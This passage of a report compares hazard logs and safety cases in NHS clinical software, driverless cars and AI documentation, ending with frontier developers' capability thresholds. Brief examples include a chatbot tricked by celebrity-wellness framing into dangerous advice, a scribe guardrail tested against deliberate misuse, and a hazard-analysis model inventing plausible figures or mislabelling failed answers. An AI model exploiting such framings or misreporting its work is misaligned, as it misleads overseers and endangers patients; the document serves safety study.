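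Two careful safety officers could rate the same hazard differently, and no test could show which was wrong. There is a reasonable case for rating hazards in words when a product is new, because nobody has counted its failures yet and a number would be a guess. The case is much weaker once a hospital has used the product for 100,000 consultations.

Organisations also fill in the initial and residual risk columns of the hazard log very differently, according to *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) by Safehand, a consultancy that runs more than 25 courses a year on the subject. Existing controls, which the official guidance describes as measures that are already in place and will stay in place, determine the initial risk. All other controls count towards the residual risk, which an organisation uses to decide whether to go live, so it may base that decision on safeguards that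 nobody has built yet.

Published hazard logs for non-AI record systems also rely on implementers to control some risks. In *Transfers of care clinical safety case v1.2*, hazard 15 is that separate fields for sex and gender could reveal a patient's gender reassignment without consent. The log lowers the rating from 4 to 3 on the assumption that whoever implements the standard will carry out the mitigations. Another NHS log starts with 15 hazards rated 3 or higher, leaves six at 3 after controls, and passes all the residual risks to the implementing organisations. This protects patients only if those organisations do their own assessment.

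### How many systems have the documents

Many NHS organisations do not appear to complete the DCB0160 assessments required for their digital tools. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in February and March 2025. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of those reported 14,747 deployments of digital tools. A product used at ten hospitals counted as ten deployments, because each hospital needs its own DCB0160 assessment.

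The researchers called a deployment fully assured if the organisation held both safety case reports for it. Among the 147 organisations that gave enough information, the median organisation had both reports for 25.6 per cent of its tools. Thirteen organisations said all their tools were fully assured, and 16 said none had any recorded assessment. Of all deployments with data, 17.3 per cent had both reports and about 70 per cent had neither.

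These figures cover all digital tools, so the rate for AI could be higher or lower. The organisations also seem to have counted tools differently, since the totals for NHS trusts (which run hospitals and other services) ranged from 3 to 1,115. Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that more than 10,000 deployments lack documented assurance. But the 147 organisations had only 9,292 deployments in total, so this figure appears to apply the 70 per cent share to tools for which nobody supplied data.

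Where a report is missing, someone may have done the analysis and lost the file. But the researchers checked only that reports existed. A hospital could hold both reports and still have a hazard log full of open entries, like the Nimrod's, so the share of tools with a sound analysis is probably below 17.3 per cent.

No central body monitors compliance, which probably explains part of the result. Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards legal requirements, but the current duty is weaker than that suggests. NHS England says that health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" them. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 replaced this with a duty to comply and allowed that duty to cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers in future versions of the standards. Its 2025 focus groups found the current compliance checks insufficient and identified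 AI as a gap. A public consultation on revising both standards, listed on the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page, was due to close on 11 September 2026.

### A wrong dose in an AI-written note

AI note-taking tools, or *ambient scribes*, record a consultation, transcribe it and use a language model to draft the clinical note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies the DCB0129 and DCB0160 standards to them. An organisation that wants a scribe should appoint a clinical safety officer, obtain the supplier's DCB0129 report, and write its own DCB0160 safety case and hazard log. The guidance suggests hazards to start from, such as missing critical information, incorrect information and delayed outputs. One of its examples is a tool that records a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.

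These duties apply whether or not the scribe is legally a medical device. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, a scribe intended to support diagnosis or treatment counts as one.

Yasmin Karsan, a clinical safety officer, described a typical error to The Pharmaceutical Journal. A patient said "I have a Seretide inhaler," and the AI wrote in its summary that the patient used it twice a day. Twice a day is a plausible dose, so a busy doctor could easily approve the sentence. The same kind of error could be fatal with some medicines, such as methotrexate, which patients with arthritis take once a week and can die from taking every day.

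Suppliers don't always publish their logs. Accurx, for example, offers the DCB0129 documents for its scribe on request. NHS England plans to publish example hazard logs for scribes during 2026 and 2027. The row below is therefore invented, but it uses the fields of the NHS template.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An approved note contains a dose or frequency that nobody stated |
| Possible cause | The patient says "I take methotrexate," and the language model adds "every day" |
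| Potential clinical impact | Another doctor prescribes from the note, and the patient takes a weekly medicine daily and dies |
| Existing controls | Doctors' training, the separate prescription record and the pharmacist's check |
| Initial risk | Major severity, medium likelihood: 3 |
| Additional controls | The scribe highlights any dose it cannot match to the transcript, and the doctor must confirm it before saving the note |
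| Residual risk | Major severity, very low likelihood: 2 |
| Owner and status | The surgery's clinical safety officer; open until an audit of approved notes |

The new controls don't make the error less harmful, so severity stays the same. The rating improves only because the officer judged the likelihood to be "very low". If the officer had written "low", the rating would still be 3, and the surgery would have to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk. To justify "very low", the officer needs to know how often the scribe invents a dose and how often doctors miss it.

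The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), published by the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, includes results from TORTUS AI's own tests of a filter that removes invented content from clinical notes. With synthetic consultations, the filter cut the share of text chunks containing such content from 2.2 to 0.3 per cent, a reduction of about 86 per cent. In real use, the share fell from 2.9 to 1.3 per cent, a reduction of about 55 per cent. A hazard log that relied on the synthetic result would have overstated the filter's effectiveness in clinics.

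The error rate here also depends on whether it is measured per chunk or per note. If each note has 20 chunks and errors occur independently, a rate of 1.3 per cent per chunk means about 23 per cent of notes contain at least one error. Most of these errors will not involve doses, and many will be harmless. For the methotrexate hazard, the surgery needs the rate of wrong doses per note.

There is less evidence about how often doctors miss the errors. NHS England requires users to review and approve every output, but it also lists overreliance on the tool as a risk. This review can become less effective as the scribe improves, because a doctor who has read 200 correct notes may skim the next one. The Medical Republic's *The 10% nobody is counting* argues that an invented dose is still a failure even if a doctor corrects it, and criticises regulators for not asking for consistent reports of such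 corrections.

Suppose one draft in 100 contains an invented dose and doctors catch nine out of ten. One approved note in 1,000 will then be wrong, and a surgery with 200 consultations a day will file about one wrong note every working week. If doctors catch only half, it will file one a day. The surgery can't tell which of these is happening unless it logs the corrections and compares some approved notes with the recordings.

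When TORTUS rated the potential harm of errors in its notes, it assumed that no clinician would review or correct them. NASA's rule for describing consequences requires the same assumption.

A measurable goal for this row could be that at most 1 approved note in 10,000 contains a dose or frequency that neither the conversation nor the patient's record supports. NHS England tells organisations to define metrics for accuracy but lets them set the limits. Its example for contracts is 99.9 per cent availability, or about nine hours of downtime a year. Computers log their own outages, but someone has to check the notes to find an invented dose. A scribe's performance varies with accents, noise and medical specialty, which is a fair reason not to set one national figure for accuracy. But a small surgery would struggle to choose a limit by itself. An audit of 300 notes, already a lot of work for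 its staff, could support a limit of only about 1 in 100.

Londonwide LMCs' *Use and adoption of AI ambient scribes in general practice* tells surgeries to read the supplier's assessment and write their own. Suppliers on NHS England's national register of scribe suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has opened an investigation of these tools. Bird & Bird's *AI scribes in the NHS from compliance questions to formal investigation* says the investigation will examine how people at local and national level understand who is accountable for the tools' safety.

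### How UL 4600 prompts for missing hazards

The company that operates a driverless taxi often also develops its driving software, so information about hazards is less likely to be lost between organisations. But nobody in the car reviews the software's decisions before they take effect, and the safety case has to cover everything a human driver would have handled.

UL 4600, a standard that the US organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, describes what such a safety case should cover. The topics include hazards, operating conditions, other road users, machine learning, maintenance and the tools engineers use to build the software. The company makes its own safety claims and has to support them, and the standard doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a road test.

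The standard relies mainly on long lists of prompts to prevent omissions. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led the drafting, sums them up as "did you think of that?" The prompts have four levels of force. A company must address every mandatory prompt and may omit a required one only if it can't apply to the company's vehicle. If the company omits a highly recommended prompt, it must record why. The remaining prompts are optional.

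*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) gives similar lists for a car's surroundings. They include seasonal changes in foliage and local driving customs as well as weather and road layout. An engineer who has tested only in winter might not think of a summer hedge that hides a stop sign. A prompt about foliage reminds the team to consider such a case, whereas HAZOP's guide words leave them to imagine it.

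A list makes each omission a decision that an assessor can question. It can still miss hazards or lead to safety that exists only on paper, so UL 4600 also calls for an independent assessment and for *safety performance indicators*, measurements linked to particular claims in the safety case. For example, a company might claim that its cars leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres of space on 99.9 per cent of passes. If the measured share falls below that, the claim is false and the company has to correct the car or the argument. The clinical hazard log has no equivalent mechanism to reopen a row automatically when doctors start finding more errors.

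### Waymo's criteria for releasing software

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published much of its method for assessing new software releases. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò et al., 2025) sets out twelve acceptance criteria. Some concern engineering, such as cybersecurity, and others driving, such as predicted collision risk and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. The paper explains what each criterion should assess but does not give numerical limits that an outsider could apply to Waymo's next release.

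Waymo's researchers have published figures for one kind of test. They modelled a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict ahead, which is a stricter comparison than the average driver. Scanlon and colleagues (2022) then reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either the model or Waymo's software. The model avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and the software avoided 75 per cent.

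This test has a clear pass condition, which is that the software does at least as well as the model. But the company also wrote the model. The crashes are ones that human drivers had, so the test can't reveal mistakes only software would make.

Crash records from real service fill part of this gap. Kusano and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver with human benchmarks for the same cities. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. This evidence is much stronger than any available for clinical scribes, but it combines many software releases. A recent fault would barely change the figure, so Waymo still needs criteria for each release.

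Waymo has also announced audits by the German testing company TÜV SÜD, including one of its remote assistance programme, in which staff advise cars in ambiguous situations. Such an audit can establish that a company has a sensible process and follows it. Readers still can't check the argument for a particular release, because Waymo has described its safety case but hasn't published it in full.

### Measuring a careful and competent driver

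The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with the goal that authorised automated vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The wording resembles the test for careless driving, in which a court compares the defendant's driving on one occasion with what it would expect of a competent and careful driver.

This goal is demanding. National crash statistics include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a fleet that only matched the average crash rate could fall well short of the goal. But the goal doesn't yet have a measure, because nobody collects crash statistics for careful drivers as a group, and a court's judgement of a single manoeuvre doesn't produce a rate for a fleet. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to bring the full system into force in the second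 half of 2027.

A regulator could test whether an automated vehicle avoids every crash that a model driver would avoid, or it could set a maximum rate of injuries per million miles. These two measures can give different results. A car might pass the first test and still cause too many injuries through errors no person would make, such as braking hard for a picture of a pedestrian on a bus. Another car might have a very low injury rate but occasionally hit someone whom any attentive driver would have avoided. The public may find the second case harder to accept, even if that car causes fewer injuries overall.

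UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Its guidance on critical situations defines a "competent and careful driver" with a numerical model. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and then 0.75 seconds to begin braking, at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 19 metres before the brakes engage. If this driver could have avoided the crash, the system should avoid it too. An engineer can test that in simulation, but the numbers apply to motorway traffic and would be little help with a child stepping out between parked cars.

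In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft global regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to the UN's vehicle rules forum, which was due to vote on it that June. The draft requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, produce a safety case and report on their vehicles in service. It relies more than Regulation 157 does on each manufacturer's argument that its vehicles are safe, because no fixed set of reaction times could cover every road.

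### Fixed conditions and missed hazards

A driverless taxi company can enforce its operating conditions. The software can block trips outside the mapped area, and the company can suspend service during a flood. Engineers can therefore test for a known set of streets and limit their claims to those streets.

A scribe's limits are easier to cross. NHS England warns that a user may, even unintentionally, instruct a scribe to produce something beyond its intended purpose. For example, a doctor could ask for a treatment plan in the box meant for background information. TORTUS built a guardrail against such instructions. According to the MHRA report, it worked against deliberate attempts in artificial tests but had little effect in real use, probably because few users tried. The report also warns that a scribe can drift outside its purpose when the model's behaviour changes, and that there is no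 established method for detecting this.

Car companies have missed hazards as well. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Exponent, an engineering firm hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. Pulling over was meant to make the situation safer, but it caused further injury. A hazard log that listed this manoeuvre only as a control would not have prompted anyone to ask when it could do harm.

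Other failures involve well-known hazards. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, and Waymo issued a software recall in December. The district said that five of the cases took place in November, after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem.

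## From model cards to hazard logs in AI documentation

AI developers often publish a model without knowing who will use it or for what, whereas a hospital knows that the scribe it buys will write clinical notes, and a taxi company decides which streets its cars may use. The developers' first standard documents therefore described the model in detail but its hazards only in general terms. Several groups have since proposed ways to add specific hazards, measures and limits, but developers have adopted few of these proposals.

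### The first model cards and system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they posted in 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019. A model card covers the model's intended use, the metrics and test data, results for different groups of people, ethical considerations and caveats. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gives error rates by age and gender and notes that the data does not record race or skin type. A reader could repeat the test and compare the error rates. But the card sets no limit on those rates and does not describe what happens to people when the program is wrong, so it contains a measure but no hazard statement or safety goal.

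A model card also covers only the model. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, compare a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. For example, if an assistant answers questions from a company's files, the danger may depend more on who can open which files than on the language model. A card for the language model inside the coding agent would not mention that the agent can write to the live order database.

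In 2022, Meta argued for documenting whole systems. OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 that year and one for its language model GPT-4 in 2023. The GPT-4 card arranged its risks by topic, such as hallucinations, privacy, cybersecurity and overreliance. It often printed an early version's answer to a dangerous request beside the released version's. These pairs show that OpenAI changed something, but not how often the released version still fails.

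### Risk sections that developers copy

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) studied what developers themselves write in these forms. In July 2024 they downloaded every model card on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics. They then used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract each risk as a short phrase. Its output matched human annotations on 90 per cent of a sample of 50 cards, and the researchers reviewed everything it extracted.

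| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Models on the site | 765,973 |
| Models with a card | 461,181 |
| Cards with a section on risks | 64,116 |
| Cards whose section described any risk | 9,668 |
| Cards left after removing copied sections | 2,672 |
| Different risks in those cards | 2,863 |

Only about 1 card in 48 described a risk. In 52,983 cards, the developer left the template's request for risk information in place without answering it.

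Much of the remaining text was vague. Some cards included warnings that a model "makes mistakes" or "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly", which would be true of almost any model. Other warnings ruled out a use, such as relying on the model alone for urgent medical decisions, without describing the error that makes it dangerous. The most specific entries were usually technical. For example, one developer warned of trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (words or parts of words). A tester can check that, but the warning doesn't identify a harm.

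Rao and colleagues also compared these cards with a set from 2022. The share with a risk section had fallen from 17 to 14 per cent, and the average length of an original section from 883 to 760 characters. They suspect that developers who adapt an existing model often reuse its card. Reusing a card is reasonable when the hazards are the same, but adapting a model for a new purpose usually changes them. For example, a developer who trains a general chatbot to answer questions about medicines creates a hazard of wrong doses, which the original developer had no reason to mention in the card.

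The researchers then used one set of categories to sort both the developers' risks and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports about harm from AI.

| Category | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
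| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

The gap is largest for malicious use, which includes scams with fake videos of real people. A model's developer may find such scams hard to foresee, but the developer of one video model had listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces" without mentioning that a fraudster could use this ability.

These percentages are a rough guide. Journalists are more likely to report a spectacular scam than a slow loss of jobs or privacy. The developers' column includes copied text every time it appears, so one popular model's risk section can be counted thousands of times. Hugging Face also hosts many models by individuals, so the study doesn't describe the long system cards of the largest AI companies. Rao and colleagues recommend that any standard format include at least the situation in which the harm might occur, which most of the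 entries they collected leave out.

### From a car's hazard to a model's requirement

Safety engineers had already worked out how to get from a hazard to a number that a model's developer can test. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method from the University of York that starts with the whole system. Their example is a self-driving car that approaches a pedestrian crossing:

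1. Engineers analyse the car as a whole and identify how a detection error could contribute to a hazard, such as the car driving on towards a person on the crossing.
2. They give the detection component a requirement that doesn't depend on any technology. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position.
3. They translate this into terms that apply to the model. Every box that the model draws around a pedestrian shall be at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

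If the smallest box that fits around a person is 100 pixels high and 40 wide, the model's box may be at most 110 by 44. A much larger box would give the car's other systems a poor estimate of where the person is. A tester can measure thousands of boxes and count how many exceed the limit.

The third requirement is not enough on its own, because a model that draws no boxes never violates it. The team also needs a limit on missed pedestrians. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that requirements under AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness. Here, performance would include how many pedestrians the model finds, and robustness would include whether it still finds them in rain or at dusk.

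The second step lets engineers take the rest of the car into account. If a radar also detects pedestrians, the camera's model may not have to be as reliable. A human supervisor can also reduce how reliable the model needs to be, although Hawkins and colleagues warn engineers to consider people's tendency to trust a machine too much. They suggest basing the acceptable level of risk on an existing system's performance, safety standards, or the views of experts and users. For a model that screens X-rays for cancer, engineers would set target rates of correct and false alarms based on how well human experts do and how closely a doctor checks the result.

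The method's later stages cover data, training, testing and installation in the car, and each produces part of a safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports a total of 34 pieces of evidence. Producing that much evidence is a lot of work for one component, and probably too much for a small developer who shares a model for free.

AMLAS also depends on the hazard analysis it starts from. The argument for the model explicitly assumes that the engineers gave the model the right requirements, so the safety case for the whole car has to include the proof that they did. AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn once from labelled examples. A language model learns mostly from ordinary text, in which nobody has labelled the damaging deletions, so AMLAS doesn't fit the coding agent as a whole.

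It could fit a small model that checks the agent's delete commands before the database runs them. A team can use the limit for the whole agent to work out what share of forbidden deletions this model may miss, then test the model on labelled commands.

### Limiting a general model to stated uses

Unlike a car, a general-purpose model is not built for a known use. Khlaaf had encountered this problem in 2022, when she and colleagues published a hazard analysis framework, developed at OpenAI, for language models that write code. They adapted a US military safety standard and added categories of harm suited to language models. A year later, she criticised that work for not making clear how to carry out the assessment across many applications.

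She proposes defining operating conditions first and then assessing each intended use separately. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. She considers it unproductive to insist that developers first work out how to evaluate a general model on every conceivable task. On this view, the company with the coding agent can ask whether the agent is safe for overnight work on an order database, but whether the language model is safe is too broad a question to answer.

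Her categories include people whom a typical model card leaves out. One of her example rows concerns a worker who labels hateful material to train a model to recognise it. The material attacks the worker's own gender identity and may cause lasting mental illness. This hazard exists before anyone uses the product, so a test of the finished model would not reveal it.

She also asks developers to specify why a human is involved, and takes nine possible roles from earlier legal research. An engineer who approves the agent's deletions might be there to correct mistakes, slow the agent down or take responsibility afterwards. If a company writes only "human in the loop" in its hazard log, readers can't tell which of these it expects. An engineer who is there to take the blame may not have the time or the information to prevent the loss.

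Khlaaf's method is laborious because there are so many combinations to assess. Her baseline lists include 8 kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which make 1,064 combinations for a single application before the assessor considers the points of attack. Most will be irrelevant, but she wants assessors to go through them even where they see no risk at first. A company that sells general access to a model cannot do this for every customer's idea. It could publish the uses it has assessed and state that it has assessed no others, which would be less reassuring than a general claim of safety but much easier to check.

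### Tracking the causes of failures

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, provides a general list of things that go wrong in building and running AI systems. A team works through the list during development, assesses each entry that applies, and keeps evidence that it has reduced the hazard's effect to a tolerable level. If the team can't reduce the effect that far, the process alerts the developer.

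Each entry has three labels. The first gives the stages of the system's life at which the problem can arise. The second shows how to treat the problem. *Overfitting*, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones, is a technical problem that developers can measure and often reduce automatically. Poor design choices are procedural, so the remedy may be to make developers write down their reasons. For a third type, which includes discrimination and privacy, technical measures exist, but people must judge which one is appropriate. The last label shows whether the problem is in the AI software or in its wider use, which helps determine who should act.

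The first entry on the list is an inadequate description of the operating conditions. Its labels mark it as a procedural problem that can arise at almost every stage and concerns the wider use, so people who know the workplace should help fix it.

Most of these entries are causes of hazards, as the *STPA Handbook* uses the term. Schnitzer and colleagues define an AI hazard as an underlying cause of the system's failure to do what its makers intended. A developer can see from such an entry what to repair, but an outsider can't tell from "overfitting" who may get hurt or how badly. In their own example, detection models have been worse at finding pedestrians with darker skin, and the causes may include unrepresentative training data or a test score that ignores the difference. A hazard log needs separate columns for the missed pedestrian and the unrepresentative data.

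Their definition also depends on a good description of what the system should do. They allow that description to include fairness, such as a requirement that a program screening job applications treat men and women equally. If the developers leave out that requirement, a program that rejects qualified women may still count as working as intended.

### A system card with a hazard log

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose combining these elements in a *Hazard-Aware System Card*. They complain that most published cards describe a system at one moment and don't list the safety problems the developer has fixed since. Their card changes with every release and includes a description of the whole system, a log of hazards found before release, a probability score and a list of safeguards for each hazard, and a record of fixed problems.

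The card also gives every hazard an identifier made up of the letters ASH (for AI Safety Hazard), the year and a running number. The format resembles the CVE identifiers that security teams use to make sure they are discussing the same software flaw. The invented card below applies the format to the coding agent.

| Part of the card | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| System description | Release 4.3: language model, memory, tools and command filter, with write access to the live order database |
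| Hazard | ASH-2026-0007: the agent deletes or overwrites order records that its task did not cover |
| Probability score | At most 1 in 10,000 overnight tasks, with 95 per cent confidence, from 30,000 tests of release 4.2 |
| Safeguard | The database refuses any delete command that a person has not approved |
| Fixed in this release | ASH-2026-0011: the command filter let through every command from a maintenance account |

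A customer who still runs release 4.2 can see from the last row that the filter in that release has a gap. The card also shows that the company tested release 4.2 and has not yet repeated the test on 4.3. An ordinary system card might include the same test result but make the difference between versions less obvious.

The probability score is the least developed part of the proposal. Sidhpurwala and colleagues define it as the probability that the hazard occurs for a given input. They leave out severity because it depends on where a customer uses the system, which the developer may not know. That is a fair reason, but the probability also depends on the customer's mix of inputs. If the agent damages records only when it moves a database, the hazard doesn't affect a customer who never moves one. Separate scores for each kind of task would let customers calculate their own risk. The proposal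 doesn't explain how to choose the kinds of input or how many trials a score needs.

The card also has no field for a limit on the failure rate, so a developer can record a rate without committing to keep it below a set level. The proposal's own worked example omits even the rate. In it, a health chatbot gives dangerous advice when users frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer gives the problem an identifying number, makes a separate safety filter more sensitive, adds an instruction to the chatbot and publishes a new card. The new entry lists stronger guardrails, but a reader can't tell whether the celebrity framing now produces dangerous advice half the time or once in 2,000 attempts.

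Developers could make a more serious omission by putting a known danger in the scope field instead of the hazard log. The proposal defines a safety hazard as *unexpected* behaviour outside the system's intent and scope, and the scope field is meant to exclude known issues that the producer has no intention or ability to fix. The danger would still appear on the card, but without a number, a probability or a safeguard.

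Sidhpurwala and colleagues discuss several objections to their own proposal. Companies would issue their own hazard numbers until a central body exists, so two companies could use the same number for different hazards. A detailed card might also help attackers, so they propose publishing the hazards and test methods but giving the exact attack prompts and filter settings only to trusted parties. This is sensible, but most customers would have to trust some claims about safeguards.

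To reduce the work of maintaining the card, they propose having software generate it whenever developers build a new release. The software can copy version numbers, test results and fixed problems from the company's records, but a person still has to identify the hazards.

### What a program can check

A company can use such a card to block a release automatically if a listed hazard has no recorded mitigation status, or if its safeguard is an older version than before. A program can run the same checks on records from many companies only if the records all use the same terms.

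*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes a vocabulary called AIRO, which has 56 types of item, such as a system, a risk and a control, and 61 kinds of link between them. A companion vocabulary, VAIR, adds 402 more specific terms. In AIRO, a hazard is one type of risk source. A risk leads to a direct consequence and then to an impact on people, society or the environment, and a control can act at any of these points.

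For the coding agent, the source could be two databases with nearly identical names. The consequence is missing orders, the impact is that customers don't receive what they paid for, and the approval gate is a control. Separate entries for consequence and impact are useful because a company might otherwise record its own loss but not its customers' loss.

Golpayegani and colleagues demonstrate the vocabulary on an invented system that watches students through their webcams during exams. The record lists the students as the people affected, lower accuracy for darker skin as a risk, and bias testing as a control. A program can use the system's field, purpose, abilities, users and affected people to work out whether European law is likely to class it as high-risk. Another program can collect the entries needed for a risk management document.

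The same tools could find more basic faults, such as a risk without a control or a test report for the wrong release. In the coding agent's card, a program could compare "4.2" with "4.3" and reject the probability score, but it could not determine whether the 30,000 tests resembled real work.

One of the researchers' real cases shows how a record could pass such checks while people remained in danger. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that an attacker will assault a victim of domestic violence again. Officers can raise the score if they think it is too low, so a program would find a control in the record and report nothing wrong. But according to an outside audit that Golpayegani and colleagues cite, officers mostly trusted the score despite warning signs.

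### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

People using these formats must still work out how each part of the system could cause harm, which is the slowest work. STPA makes this analysis systematic, and Rismani and colleagues needed to adapt only a few of its steps for AI systems, but an analyst must consider every command in four ways. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that uses a language model to do much of this work.

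The model first proposes the losses, the hazards and a diagram of who controls what. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe command or a reason why none applies, so it can't skip a combination. It also writes a constraint to prevent each unsafe command.

The model must follow 21 rules, including "Every safety constraint must contain a measurable or testable condition." Others require a way to verify each constraint and someone responsible for it. Separate software checks the finished text and marks words such as "adequate" and "timely" as errors. The tool will not produce a PDF or email the report until the errors are gone or an engineer writes down a reason for overriding the block.

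To test the rules, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented references and overconfident conclusions. They collected 300 responses under five sets of instructions and scored each from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.03 without rules, 1.05 with general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with the 21 rules. The share of requests with fully safe answers also rose from 10 to 80 per cent with the 21 rules. Specific instructions clearly improved the text, but the researchers also wrote the scoring guide, and no safety engineers scored the answers independently.

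A testable constraint can also contain the wrong number. The rule's example sentence requires a warning within 200 milliseconds when a sensor reading exceeds "threshold X". It passes the test for vague words, but X has no value and nobody has explained why 200 milliseconds is fast enough. A language model could satisfy the rule by making up a plausible figure, and a reader might trust that figure more than an accurate "to be determined".

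The experiment on answers did not measure how many hazards the tool missed, but other results give reason for concern. The researchers had five models analyse an automatic brake, a medical pump and a drone's landing system under the same rules. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe commands per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The longer lists may contain repetition, and both models were more than a year old, so newer ones may do better. Nobody knows how many unsafe commands a complete list would contain, so neither count shows what share the model found.

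The empty slots don't solve this problem, because the software creates them only for the controllers and commands in the model's own diagram. If the diagram of the coding agent's system leaves out the maintenance account, the report has no slots for it and still looks complete once the model fills the rest. Filled slots can also mislead. When one model cut off eight of its answers, the tool recorded them as "not applicable" and noted the failure in its log. Someone who reads only the report could mistake these entries for the model's judgements.

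Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can miss hazards specific to a field and rate severity incorrectly, so they want a qualified engineer to review its output. They consider a comparison with human experts the most important remaining check.

Such a comparison could also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both the experts and the tool missed. Suppose the experts find 40 hazards, the tool finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The tool has then found 60 per cent of the experts' hazards. If it finds the same share of all hazards, its 30 imply a total of about 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the experts and the tool search independently. Language models learn from texts that experts write, so they may miss the same hazards, in which case the true number missing from both lists would be higher.

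### Which formats developers use

AI developers widely use the older formats. Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their main models, that Meta has published 22 for systems such as the Facebook and Instagram feeds, and that Google mostly uses model cards. Microsoft's Transparency Notes serve much the same purpose. Each company chooses its own headings and measures, and most cards are written for people to read and contain little that a program could compare.

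The newer formats have mostly stayed in research. Sidhpurwala and colleagues have released a template and sample code for their card but name no product that comes with one. Schnitzer and colleagues tried their process on an AI system for a power grid at Siemens, but that doesn't show that the company uses it elsewhere. AIRO has been used somewhat more. IBM Research built it into a tool for cataloguing AI risks, and researchers at Nokia Bell Labs have used the scheme for identifying high-risk systems. Golpayegani and colleagues found both uses by reviewing 121 studies that cite their work, most of which only mention it.

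OpenAI's 2022 hazard analysis framework is the clearest case of a leading developer using the vocabulary of safety engineering for a language model. Since then, the largest companies have focused on a few severe dangers. Anthropic, for example, aligns safety tests in its system cards with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

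## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

For the most severe dangers, AI developers' safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. Developers rarely write down a hazard with a failure rate for these dangers. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's.

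The company with the coding agent could count damaged records over 30,000 test tasks. Nobody can count epidemics that start with a chatbot's advice, because there is no record of such events, and their likelihood depends on how many people try to cause one as well as on the model. But a developer can test before release whether the model gives advice that would help someone cause an epidemic. In terms of NASA's four-part sentence, the frameworks limit the condition (the model has this ability) because developers can't measure the departure (somebody uses it in an attack).

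### From severe harm to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, at which a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, at which it could create an unprecedented danger. The table shows one biological and one cyber threshold.

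| Step | Biological and chemical, High | Cybersecurity, Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Terrorists without state backing attack more often with known agents | One attacker causes a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself |
| Ability | The model gives people with basic technical training enough extra help to create a known threat | The model, unaided, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
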